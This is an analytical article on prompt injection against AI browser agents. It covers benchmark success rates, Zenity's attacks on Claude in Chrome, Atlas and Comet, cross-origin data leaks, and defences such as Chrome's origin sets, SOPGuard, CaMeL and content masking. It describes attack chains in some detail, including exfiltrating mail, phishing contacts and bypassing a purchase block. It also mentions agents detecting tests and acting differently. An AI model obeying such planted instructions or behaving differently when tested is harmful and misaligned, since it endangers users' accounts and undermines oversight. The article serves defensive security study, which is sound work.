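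In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the biggest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 test scenarios. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

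Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that ranks its own model first, although an outside firm built the benchmark. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections. The article is a secondhand account of figures OpenAI reported in October. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so it failed nearly 300 times as often against indirect injections, the kind that concerns browser agents. Its 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections can't be compared with Anthropic's figures because the tests differ.

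Some testers also report successful attacks where others found none. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider. These include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has successfully attacked. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. If the claim is right, the other benchmarks recorded no successes against that model because of the attacks they used.

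### The arithmetic of rare failures

If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n exposures succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 exposures. For the agent to have a 99% chance of resisting all of 10,000 exposures, p would have to be about one in a million.

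An exposure here is a page or message that contains an attack. Most pages don't contain one, so a careful user might take years to encounter a hundred exposures. An attacker who knows the user's email address can reach that number sooner by sending a hundred messages.

Readers can use the published figures to check how well the independence assumption holds. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction based on the first-attempt rate.

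| Model and test | First attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

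In every row, these attackers succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attack always worked in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, its success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100.

It can be too optimistic for others. A first-attempt rate doesn't reflect what an attacker learns from failures, and attempts against different users aren't independent when their agents share a model.

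If no attack succeeds in N independent trials, the true success rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which comes from setting the chance of seeing no successes, (1 − p)ᴺ, equal to 5% and solving for the true rate p. For Opus 5's 129 scenarios, the bound is 2.3%. Opus 5's other results suggest that the true rate is far lower, but if it were 2.3%, a user would have about a 90% chance of suffering at least one successful attack in 100 independent exposures. To bring the bound down to one in a million, Anthropic would need about three million trials without a failure.

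The rule of three assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet in use. Attackers choose theirs on purpose, so more trials would not fix this larger problem. When the attacks changed, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign went from 2% to 96%, more than sampling error could plausibly explain. A reader of a system card should therefore check how the testers made their attacks before how many they ran.

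A test can also mislead if the agent detects that it is being tested, because it may then act differently. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team tests auto browse on thousands of imitation websites, which keeps the tests repeatable and prevents them from affecting real sites. An early approach put the copies at an obviously artificial address, which the team found easily revealed the test. Now the agent goes to what looks like the real address, and software intercepts the request and serves the copy. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't establish that the agent never detects a test.

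Because of these difficulties, some researchers skip the estimate, assume the attacker already controls the model, and test the rest of the system.

### Attacks on finished products

Zenity's Black Hat demonstrations in August 2026 came from a study of five products that people use. The researchers found more than 20 problems, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. Their published attacks typically begin when a user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as accept a calendar invitation.

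Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports serious results for every vendor. An attack on Claude in Chrome needed only one email and a request to summarise the inbox. It took the victim's Gmail messages, shared their entire Google Drive and took over several other accounts, even when the user had set Claude to ask before acting. An attack on Comet extracted the contents of a password manager, and one on Copilot in Edge leaked the user's browsing history.

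Press accounts disagree about which product held up best. SC Media wrote that only Gemini in Chrome did well, partly because Zenity's researchers couldn't get it to interfere with local files. Gulf News chose Atlas. Zenity Labs' own write-up, *Grand Theft Atlas*, calls Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser we have tested". Zenity's overview of all five products also reports that Gemini gave an attacker control of the victim's computer through a programming tool running there. This is hard to reconcile with SC Media's account and weakens the case for ranking Gemini first, though Google still has the better record on repairs.

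Atlas earned the description because it had no access to the user's files or to services running on the user's machine, and it had classifiers for pages and addresses as well as confirmation steps for sensitive actions. A crude attack that had worked on Comet failed against Atlas, which identified the malicious page at once. To make the agent message the user's contacts, the researchers had to get past four defences, all of them probabilistic guardrails. One was the rule that Atlas must ask before sending a message, which existed only as an instruction to the model. The researchers eventually got past all four, and Atlas sent a phishing message to everyone in the victim's WhatsApp contacts.

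The fifth defence was deterministic code in Atlas that prevented the agent from pressing the final button to buy something on Amazon. The researchers gave up trying to get past it after a couple of days. They instead had the agent ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order, and the assistant did. The code correctly blocked the button, but the user needed it to block purchases however they were made.

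Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming people about AI agents. Its account of the Atlas attacks doesn't say how often they worked, so their success rate can't be compared with Anthropic's. The account is still good evidence about the limits of testing. Atlas's developer had trained the model specifically against injection and run an automated attacker on it, but a small outside team without access to the model's reasoning still got through. Zenity reported the attacks in January 2026, and the models and safeguards have changed since. Somebody would have to test again after each update to find out whether the same attacks still work.

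### Raising the attacker's cost

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and hopes that finding weaknesses early and fixing them quickly will keep making attacks more expensive. Spam filters work in roughly this way. They miss some spam but catch enough to make most campaigns unprofitable, so people keep using email.

Much of this is right. Most attackers are not teams of specialists with large computing budgets, and a classifier that stops copied injections protects users from many of them. A vendor can also spot an attack on one user and protect everyone else by the next day, which no individual could do.

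The comparison fails in a few places. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment or refund the customer, but nobody can make a medical record private again once a stranger has read it. When a spam filter misses a message, the sender still has to persuade a person. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents* points out that an injection instead targets an agent that already has the power to act.

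Attacks may also take too little effort for the argument to hold. In one representative run, MUZZLE took about 15 minutes to produce an attack that deleted a user's account, though the agent was undefended. An attacker also has to write an injection only once to use it against many agents. If 10,000 agents read a public comment containing an injection that succeeds against 0.2% of them, which was the first-attempt success rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the attacker gets 20 accounts.

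Quick patching has had mixed results so far. Perplexity responded to Zenity's findings by blocking Comet's access to local files in code, but Zenity got around the block twice because each fix covered only the route Zenity had reported. The Claude and Atlas vulnerabilities, which Zenity reported in late 2025 and early 2026, were still unpatched in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Zenity Labs says there is no single bug to fix in the Atlas attacks, because the agent is designed to read content and act on it.

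On the day Anthropic announced its Chrome extension, Willison (2025) repeated in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that he expected the whole idea to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. Attack success rates have since fallen further than his view might have suggested. Managing the risk as email providers manage spam already seems reasonable for tasks where a mistake does little harm and can be reversed, such as comparing prices while logged out, but it is a poor fit for an inbox or a bank account.

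It also depends on knowing the losses. Banks count what fraud costs them and adjust their checks accordingly. In one of Zenity's attacks on Comet, the agent handed over the user's passwords while the requested task appeared to finish normally. Victims who don't notice an attack won't report it, so the vendor will undercount successful attacks by an unknown amount.

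## Isolating websites and accounts from one another

When a model follows a planted instruction, the damage depends on what else the agent can reach. Browser developers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when just visiting a bad website could expose someone to an attack. Computer scientist Franziska Roesner told the University of Washington's news service that she had to be very careful then about which sites she visited. The same-origin policy, introduced in 1995, helped change that by limiting what a malicious page could do to other sites. Researchers and vendors now want similar limits for agents, so that an injection on one site can't reach the user's accounts on others.

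### How an agent carries data between sites

What an agent reads on a page stays in its context after it leaves. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an insurance claim and then comment on a Reddit post. If the post contains a planted instruction to include the claim number, the agent can copy the number from its context without going back to the insurer's site. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the planted text to a script that runs in the agent, where the same-origin policy does not apply.

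Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens with SOPBench, a test that consists mostly of imitation websites. Each run starts on a private site, such as a bank or pharmacy, where the agent handles some of the user's data. The agent then moves to a site where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal that data. They ran Atlas three times on each of 50 pairs of sites, and their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker can own the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post as a user. The everyday risk is lower, because every run contained an attack and the agent had always just handled the data that the attacker wanted.

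Data can also leak without an attack. In another test, a public page embedded a private page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise the whole page in a text box on the public page. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, copied private data into the public page every time, with each of three models. It leaked nothing when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection. These accidental leaks therefore seem to depend on whether the browser shows the agent both sites at once.

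### The University of Washington study

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined how seven agentic browsers make such choices. They built small test pages about a fictional Alice, listing cats as an animal she liked on the main page and horses in a frame embedded from another origin. If an agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read across the boundary between origins. They used other pages to test whether agents could read other tabs, type into forms or see what the user had entered in a password field.

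| Browser | Reads embedded frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types on pages when asked | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Only by switching to agent mode | No |
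| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The four agents that read embedded frames could also type on pages without switching modes, which gave them both abilities an attacker needs to move data between sites. In the study's main attack, the user visits the attacker's page, which contains an embedded frame from another site, and asks for a summary. The page also contains instructions for the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter the result in a form, which then submits itself to the attacker.

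This worked on Atlas in agent mode. It also worked in reverse, when a malicious frame took content from the page around it. The reverse seems more worrying in practice because advertisements routinely appear beside private content, while many sensitive sites refuse to load inside another site's page or don't recognise the user's login when they do.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a simplified injection and didn't try to write sophisticated ones. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused to follow it, so the study established only that these three met the other conditions for the attack. Zenity demonstrated working injections against all three in August 2026. OpenAI had declined the Washington report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection. That is a weak reason to leave the design unchanged, because isolation matters most when the model has already failed.

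The same access allows an attacker to forge actions. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension with permission to work on every site, so it can insert its own JavaScript into any page or frame. In a demonstration that required the user's confirmation, an embedded frame got Claude to alter the page around it. In their FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn users against Claude in particular for this reason. The study didn't test OpenAI's Chrome extension, which also requests access to all sites and should be tested for the same weakness.

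Data can also pass between sites through the agent's memory. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list all of Alice's favourite animals from pages it had visited earlier on different sites. An agent that combines information from different sites this way could later give a user a phishing site's phone number as their bank's. Isolating tabs and frames wouldn't prevent this if the agent stored everything in one memory.

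According to the University of Washington, browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. The combination of permissions also matters. For example, Copilot read other tabs without asking but couldn't type on any page, so it had fewer ways to send out what it had read.

### Four kinds of data flow

An article from a security company, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, offers a more general way to find such combinations. Published in January 2026, it divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's conversation and local state, the servers that run its model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It then names four risky flows between them:

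- Injection brings a stranger's text into the agent's context.
- Context in (CTX_IN) brings in private data, for example from a site where the user has logged in.
- Reverse context in (REV_CTX_IN) uses the context to change the user's own browsing state, such as their logins or history.
- Context out (CTX_OUT) sends data from the context to the outside, where an attacker can see it.

An injection alone can only mislead the user. If the agent can also make outside requests, the attacker can obtain the conversation. If the agent can read logged-in sites as well, the attacker can also obtain account data.

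Trail of Bits demonstrated these combinations on several products, which it did not name because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one attack, the agent read the user's name on a logged-in site and then tried to open an address with that name in front of `wikipedia.org`. No such page exists, but anyone watching the traffic can read the address if the computer looks it up without encryption. A list of approved sites that included Wikipedia did not stop this. In another attack, a page got the agent to open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information.

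As a long-term remedy, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list the origin of everything in the agent's context. With an empty list, the agent could make requests freely. With one origin, it could contact only that origin, and with two or more it could make no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. The rule is simple enough for ordinary code to enforce, but it would stop the agent from visiting a second shop's website to compare prices.

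### Chrome's layers

Google has tried to keep such tasks possible. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) assumes that an injection can reach the planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses actions. The design surrounds the planner with checks.

A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered text, so an attacker can't write instructions to it directly. After a veto, the planner revises its plan, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing. But if the user has asked the agent to pay an invoice, the critic may be unable to tell from the metadata alone that a payment would go to a fraudster.

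Chrome's main form of isolation is the Agent Origin Set. The design keeps two lists for each session:

- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may see. If an embedded frame's origin isn't on the list, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. Like the critic, it isn't exposed to untrusted web content. The planner can propose a new origin but can't add one without the function's approval, and Chrome also checks a new origin when a page automatically redirects to it. A hijacked agent could then pass data only among the sites on the lists. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

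Chrome also limits model-written web addresses to known, public ones. This should stop the Wikipedia trick, since an address containing the user's name wouldn't normally be known. Trail of Bits also leaked data by putting it into Google searches alongside rare words whose use the attacker could monitor. An address check may not catch this if the agent types the words into a search box.

While the agent works, a classifier scans each page for injections and blocks actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. The model can't read the password directly. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages, and it records its steps in a work log so that the user can stop it.

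Only some of these protections are deterministic. Ordinary code checks the addresses and compares sites with the list of sensitive ones. The critic and the injection classifier are models, and recognising a purchase or message also depends at least partly on a model. The origin sets rely on both code and a model. The browser can enforce the lists in code, but a variant of the critic decides whether to add a new origin. If that model adds the wrong site, the code will let the agent use it.

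### What Google has shipped

Parker described the full design in December 2025 but wrote that the initial version tracked only the read-writable set. Auto browse launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In the Washington tests around that date, Gemini read embedded frames from other origins. A missing read-only list would explain this, but the gating function could also have classified the test frames as relevant.

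In April, Google's security team was adjusting the layers in response to real use (Bawa, 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*). The fullest later account is *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), from August. It repeats that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, and adds that Chrome's history marks the background pages the agent visited and that employers can apply their data-loss rules to agents. It doesn't mention a separate read-only list, so Google's public statements don't establish whether that list has shipped.

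Parker expects people to be able to audit the origin sets within the browser itself. Outsiders can check part of that claim because Chrome is built on the open-source project Chromium, whose public files include the agent's site policy and tests for its origin checks. However, Chromium's settings allow the browser to request approval for a new origin from either a server or the user. Under another setting, called "dark launch", the browser queries the server but only logs the answer. Someone reading the code can't tell which settings Google has turned on for a particular user, or how the server decides.

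The code for these checks (Chromium, 2025) includes a command that can turn them off when the browser starts. A web page can't normally choose how someone starts their browser, which limits the risk, but a reviewer still has to check the running configuration as well as the code.

### Logged-out mode, separate profiles and cloud browsers

Users can get some isolation much more easily by giving the agent a browser without their logins, which Trail of Bits recommends as a short-term measure. The agent's browser would have its own cookies, history and storage, so it couldn't read the user's accounts or change which accounts they were signed in to. This would have stopped the Comet attack when it reached the user's mailbox, because Gmail would have asked for a password.

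Atlas offered a logged-out state for its agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the logged-in setting persisted once a user chose it, so someone who turned it on to check an order could easily leave it on for the next task. Such a setting would be safer if it returned to logged-out after each task, though users would have to log in more often.

A separate browser profile provides partial isolation. The user can create one just for the agent and log in there only to the shop. A prompt injection in a shop review then can't reach the user's main mailbox, but it can still use the shop account. Each account the user adds to the profile weakens the protection, because accounts in the same profile aren't isolated from one another.

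A cloud browser runs on a provider's servers, which also keeps the agent away from files and programs on the user's computer. The browser normally starts without the user's logins. Once the user signs in to a site there, an attacker can use an injection to misuse that account as in a local browser, and the user's session is on the provider's servers.

These measures are deterministic as long as the software keeps the cookies apart, and a user can check that the agent is not logged in to a site by opening it in the agent's browser. But they also remove the access that makes an agent useful. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in again when a task needs an account, and accepts that this adds friction. The loss is small when the agent is comparing prices or researching a trip.

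### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS to restore a check between origins while letting the agent keep its logins. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin in a database. Before the agent types text into a site, SOPGuard looks up where that text came from. If any of it came from another origin, SOPGuard shows a pop-up listing the origins so the user can approve or deny the action.

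Data is harder to track once the agent has changed it. If the agent reads figures from a bank and calculates their average, the average should carry the bank's label too. SOPGuard asks the agent's own model to list which earlier data each new piece of text came from, because labeling everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited would cause constant false alarms.

Ordinary code compares the labels, but a model supplies some of them. Wang and colleagues tested how well models label data from two to ten origins and scored the overlap between the models' labels and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The two stronger models scored at least 0.955. If a model omits a label, data could get through without a warning, and an attacker who knew how SOPGuard worked might try to cause such an omission with a planted instruction.

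In SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised flows, meaning those the user had not approved, to zero. Anyone who clicks "approve" on every pop-up would get much less protection. The section on user approval discusses how carefully people read these requests. Across four benchmarks, including SOPBench, SOPGuard added about 2% to 6% to running time and had no measurable effect on task completion.

SOPGuard also compares exact origins, so it treats `www.example.com` and `example.com` as different origins. If a company splits its service across several addresses, SOPGuard could warn about data moving within the company's own site. Chromium's code has a setting that can make its check on new origins work by site, which would avoid some of these warnings.

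### Whether restoring the same-origin policy is enough

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the policy is neither sufficient nor necessary for protecting users. It isn't sufficient because private data can leak within one origin. In an Instagram example from Trail of Bits, the attacker sent the user a direct message containing an injection, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages. If the agent had a tool for using the page, it could send them back to the attacker through the Instagram chat. Neither SOPGuard nor the rule Trail of Bits proposes would block that last step, because the data never leaves Instagram.

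The shop page has the same problem. Suppose the user is logged in and asks the agent to buy the £79 earbuds, but the stranger's review tries to make the agent do one of three other things.

| Measure | Email the card details to a stranger | Post them in a public reply | Buy something else with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding embedded frames | No effect, since the review is on the main page | No effect | No effect |
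| Chrome's origin sets | Blocks it if webmail isn't relevant to the task | Allows it, so the other layers must catch it | Allows it, so the other layers must catch it |
| Logged-out mode | The agent can't see a saved card | The agent can't see a saved card | The agent can't charge a saved card |
| Separate profile or cloud browser, logged in only to the shop | The agent has no mailbox, but might send the details another way | No effect | No effect |
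| Trail of Bits' proposed rule | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |
| SOPGuard | Asks the user | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

Only logged-out mode stops all three attacks, but it also prevents the agent from using the saved card for the purchase the user wanted. Chrome's other layers may well catch the unwanted reply or purchase. The critic could reject a reply as unrelated to buying earbuds, and the agent should pause before paying. But a purchase of slightly the wrong item from the right shop would be harder for the critic to reject. These protections depend on models rather than on the separation of origins.

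Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard under harsher conditions, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted content, and more than half of their attacks succeeded. A working cross-origin check would still have interrupted the Comet attack and the Washington attack on Atlas, because both moved data between origins. SOPGuard also needs no help from site operators, whereas the alternative Zverev and colleagues propose requires operators to label parts of their pages.

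Their claim that the policy isn't necessary is based on tasks such as the laptop comparison, which have to move data across origins. In their own tests, 22 of the 56 legitimate tasks do this. SOPGuard allows these flows if the user approves them, so the tasks are interrupted rather than failing outright. But its labels record only the origin, so it would show the same kind of warning for a laptop's public price as for the user's bank balance.

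The argument is convincing against a rule that treats every crossing between origins as suspect. Origins still matter, and Zverev and colleagues use them to list which sites the user trusts and which may receive a piece of data. A browser would also need to know who may read each piece of data, so that it could let the laptop's price through but keep the card details out of a public reply. It would need to know who wrote each part of the page to prevent the review from determining what the agent buys.

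## Separating the user's instructions from page content

A stranger's review can take over an agent only if the model that chooses the agent's actions reads it. Hiding every review from the agent would prevent this, but users often want the agent to consider them. Researchers have therefore designed agents in which one model reads the reviews and another chooses the actions.

### The dual-model pattern

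*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent between two language models. A planning model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the designer assumes it could start obeying an attacker at any moment. A controller, made of ordinary software, passes material between them.

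For example, when a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the planning model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The planning model then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planning model sends a command to show `$VAR2` to the user. The planning model handles only the two variable names, so an instruction in the email cannot reach it.

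The summary needs the same precautions as the email, because an injection can make the quarantined model repeat the attacker's instruction in its output. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because an answer such as "urgent" can't contain the attacker's instruction.

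Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes agents harder to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planning model would undo the protection. Untrusted text also still reaches the user, so an attacker could use a summary to persuade them to paste a block of scrambled characters into a website, and those characters might contain their private data.

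### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, pointed out another gap. In its example, retold in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, which the planning model can't read, so it relies on the quarantined model to find the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the document there.

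The paper's own system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Before any model reads the notes, the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
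send_email(to=address, attachment=get_document(title))
```

An interpreter runs these lines in order and tags each value with its source and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so if the notes are untrusted, the address is too.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow the agent to look up notes, but allow `send_email` only when the recipient's address is on the user's list of known contacts. If the address isn't on the list, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

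*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email would let a hijacked agent send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks each message and the source of its contents. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to work out in advance where a program's data can go, and recommends a smaller language designed for security.

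CaMeL's developers reported that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel services. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, later re-ran the benchmark by connecting CaMeL's published code to it through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

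The adapter may have caused some of these failures, and the developers of a rival system had little reason to tune CaMeL. However, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapted AgentDojo for groups of cooperating agents, also found that agents completed substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. CaMeL's security on this benchmark looks solid, but how much it reduces task completion is much less certain.

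### Why the web is harder

Each tool in AgentDojo has a fixed effect. `send_email` always sends an email, so a planning model can write a program that calls it without any input from the environment, and a policy can restrict who receives the message. The effect of a click in a browser depends on what is on the screen, so a policy can't distinguish a purchase from a deletion using only the command and its coordinates. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots, but leaves out its policies, partly for this reason.

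Planning is also harder when the model has no access to the shop's page, because it lacks details such as the checkout button's label and whether a cookie banner is covering the button. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* that many buttons appear only after an earlier click.

For some requests, the next step depends on what a page says. Chow and colleagues sort web tasks by how much of the work a program can fix in advance:

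- To put the highest-rated headphones under $200 in the basket, a program can search, sort and add the product without any model reading the page.
- To summarise a product's reviews, the program still has fixed steps, but a quarantined model has to read the text.
- To open the boss's latest email and do whatever it says, the agent has to take its steps from the email. Nobody can write this plan in advance, so designs that fix the plan can't support the task securely.

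*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), a position paper, applied this kind of analysis to WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on test versions of websites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. It found that a fixed program could complete 81% of the tasks without a model reading anything during the run. The rest needed a model to interpret text, but no task required the agent to get new steps from a page.

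This is encouraging, but benchmark tasks have to be self-contained so that a program can score them. People who want help with an inbox probably ask for open-ended work more often. The analysis also assumed that every site offers a complete set of operations with known effects, but most sites don't.

### Planning before seeing the page

Foerster and colleagues leave websites as they are and have the planning model write a much longer plan, which must cover every situation the model can anticipate. In each part of the plan, a quarantined model that can interpret images describes the current screen. Another quarantined call compares the description with a condition written into the plan, such as a cookie banner being visible, and returns true or false. The program then takes the matching branch and clicks at coordinates supplied by the quarantined model. The planning model never receives any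 of these outputs.

These plans average 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan is fallback code that a given run doesn't use.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. Repeated attempts may be acceptable for changing a font, but they are poorly suited to buying earbuds because a failed attempt could leave the user with the wrong order.

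*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss when it tested Foerster's design on 400 WebArena tasks, with three newer models in the quarantined role. The design completed 13% of the tasks on average, while an undefended agent completed 55%. Choudhary and colleagues were also promoting their own design. They tested Foerster's design with GPT-5, a 2025 model, as the planner. A stronger planner might recover some of the loss, since Foerster and colleagues had found that success depends mainly on the planner.

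Chow and colleagues instead give the planning model better tools. For each website, they hand-built a documented list of operations, such as searching for products or adding one to the basket. Their agent, Baya, writes its program from this list and tests it on invented data before running it on the live site. If the program fails, the planning model receives only a restricted error report, because a full one might contain an attacker's text.

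Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary agent that used only the browser. An ordinary agent that could also call site operations directly completed 66.7%, so roughly half of the improvement probably came from better tools rather than the separation. Baya took more than five times as long as the browser-only agent. On the WASP benchmark, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% succeeded against the browser-only agent.

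Most of the effort goes into preparing the list. For example, the test shop's documentation described product options as optional, but orders for clothes failed without a size and colour, so someone had to discover that and write it down. Chow and colleagues leave automating this work to future research, so for now Baya suits a few heavily used sites better than the open web.

### Masking what strangers wrote

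*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a design called UCM. Before the agent sees a page, software replaces each part that strangers wrote, such as a review, comment or advertisement, with a labeled placeholder. The agent still sees a shop's menus, prices and buttons, so it can choose one action at a time as usual and doesn't need a complete plan in advance.

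When the agent needs something from a hidden review, it asks a quarantined model a question about that review and specifies the form of the answer. The answer can be true or false, a number within a set range, a date, or one of up to ten listed options. Ordinary code rejects anything else. A forum post might claim that the user's session has expired and link to a fake login page, but the quarantined model can't return that link as a number or a date. UCM also limits the agent to five questions about each element, which makes it harder to extract hidden text piece by piece.

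On ten purpose-built websites, agents with UCM completed about as many tasks as undefended agents and cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. Some tasks cost less because the agent had less clutter to read. On GitLab, the agent couldn't complete tasks that required free text, such as finding a contributor's email address. UCM can let the quarantined model return text in these cases, but only after the user approves it.

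Masking depends on knowing which parts of a page strangers wrote. Nikolić and colleagues would prefer site operators to mark these parts, and found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. If an operator doesn't do this, software can remove the page's text and a model can then infer the untrusted parts from the structure that remains. Because the model never sees the text, a planted instruction can't influence its labels. On the same three sites, this method missed 0% to 8.5% of the groups of untrusted elements.

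Choudhary and colleagues use masking to fix a weakness in planning for on-screen tasks. A plan may correctly include clicking a post's upvote button, but a model still has to find that button on the screen. In a test of Foerster's design, they planted content that made the quarantined model return the position of a different post's downvote button. The agent clicked it in four of five runs, even though the attack hadn't changed the plan.

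Choudhary and colleagues' own design, Secure-CUA, finds buttons on a masked page and writes a new, short program for each action. The program sets what the agent may ask about the hidden text and how it may use the answers. A variable stands in for free text, so the agent can copy a review into a form without showing it to the planning model. Secure-CUA completed 54% of the 400 WebArena tasks, almost as many as the undefended agent, but took about three times as long. The researchers tested only Secure-CUA's usefulness. Their security claim is based on a proof that assumes, among other things, that their handwritten masking rules label all attacker-controlled content as untrusted.

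An outsider can check this kind of separation more easily than whether a model will always resist manipulation. A reviewer can record everything the planning model receives and look for text that a stranger wrote. The code for UCM, Baya and Foerster's design is public, so anyone can do this with the research versions. With a product that runs on a vendor's servers, an outsider would need the vendor's cooperation. For masking, the reviewer also has to check each site's labels and recheck them when the layout changes.

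### What false data can still do

Fixing the plan in advance stops a stranger from adding steps, but data injection is still possible. False data, such as the fake invoice, can change the values a step uses or influence which of the planned steps the agent takes.

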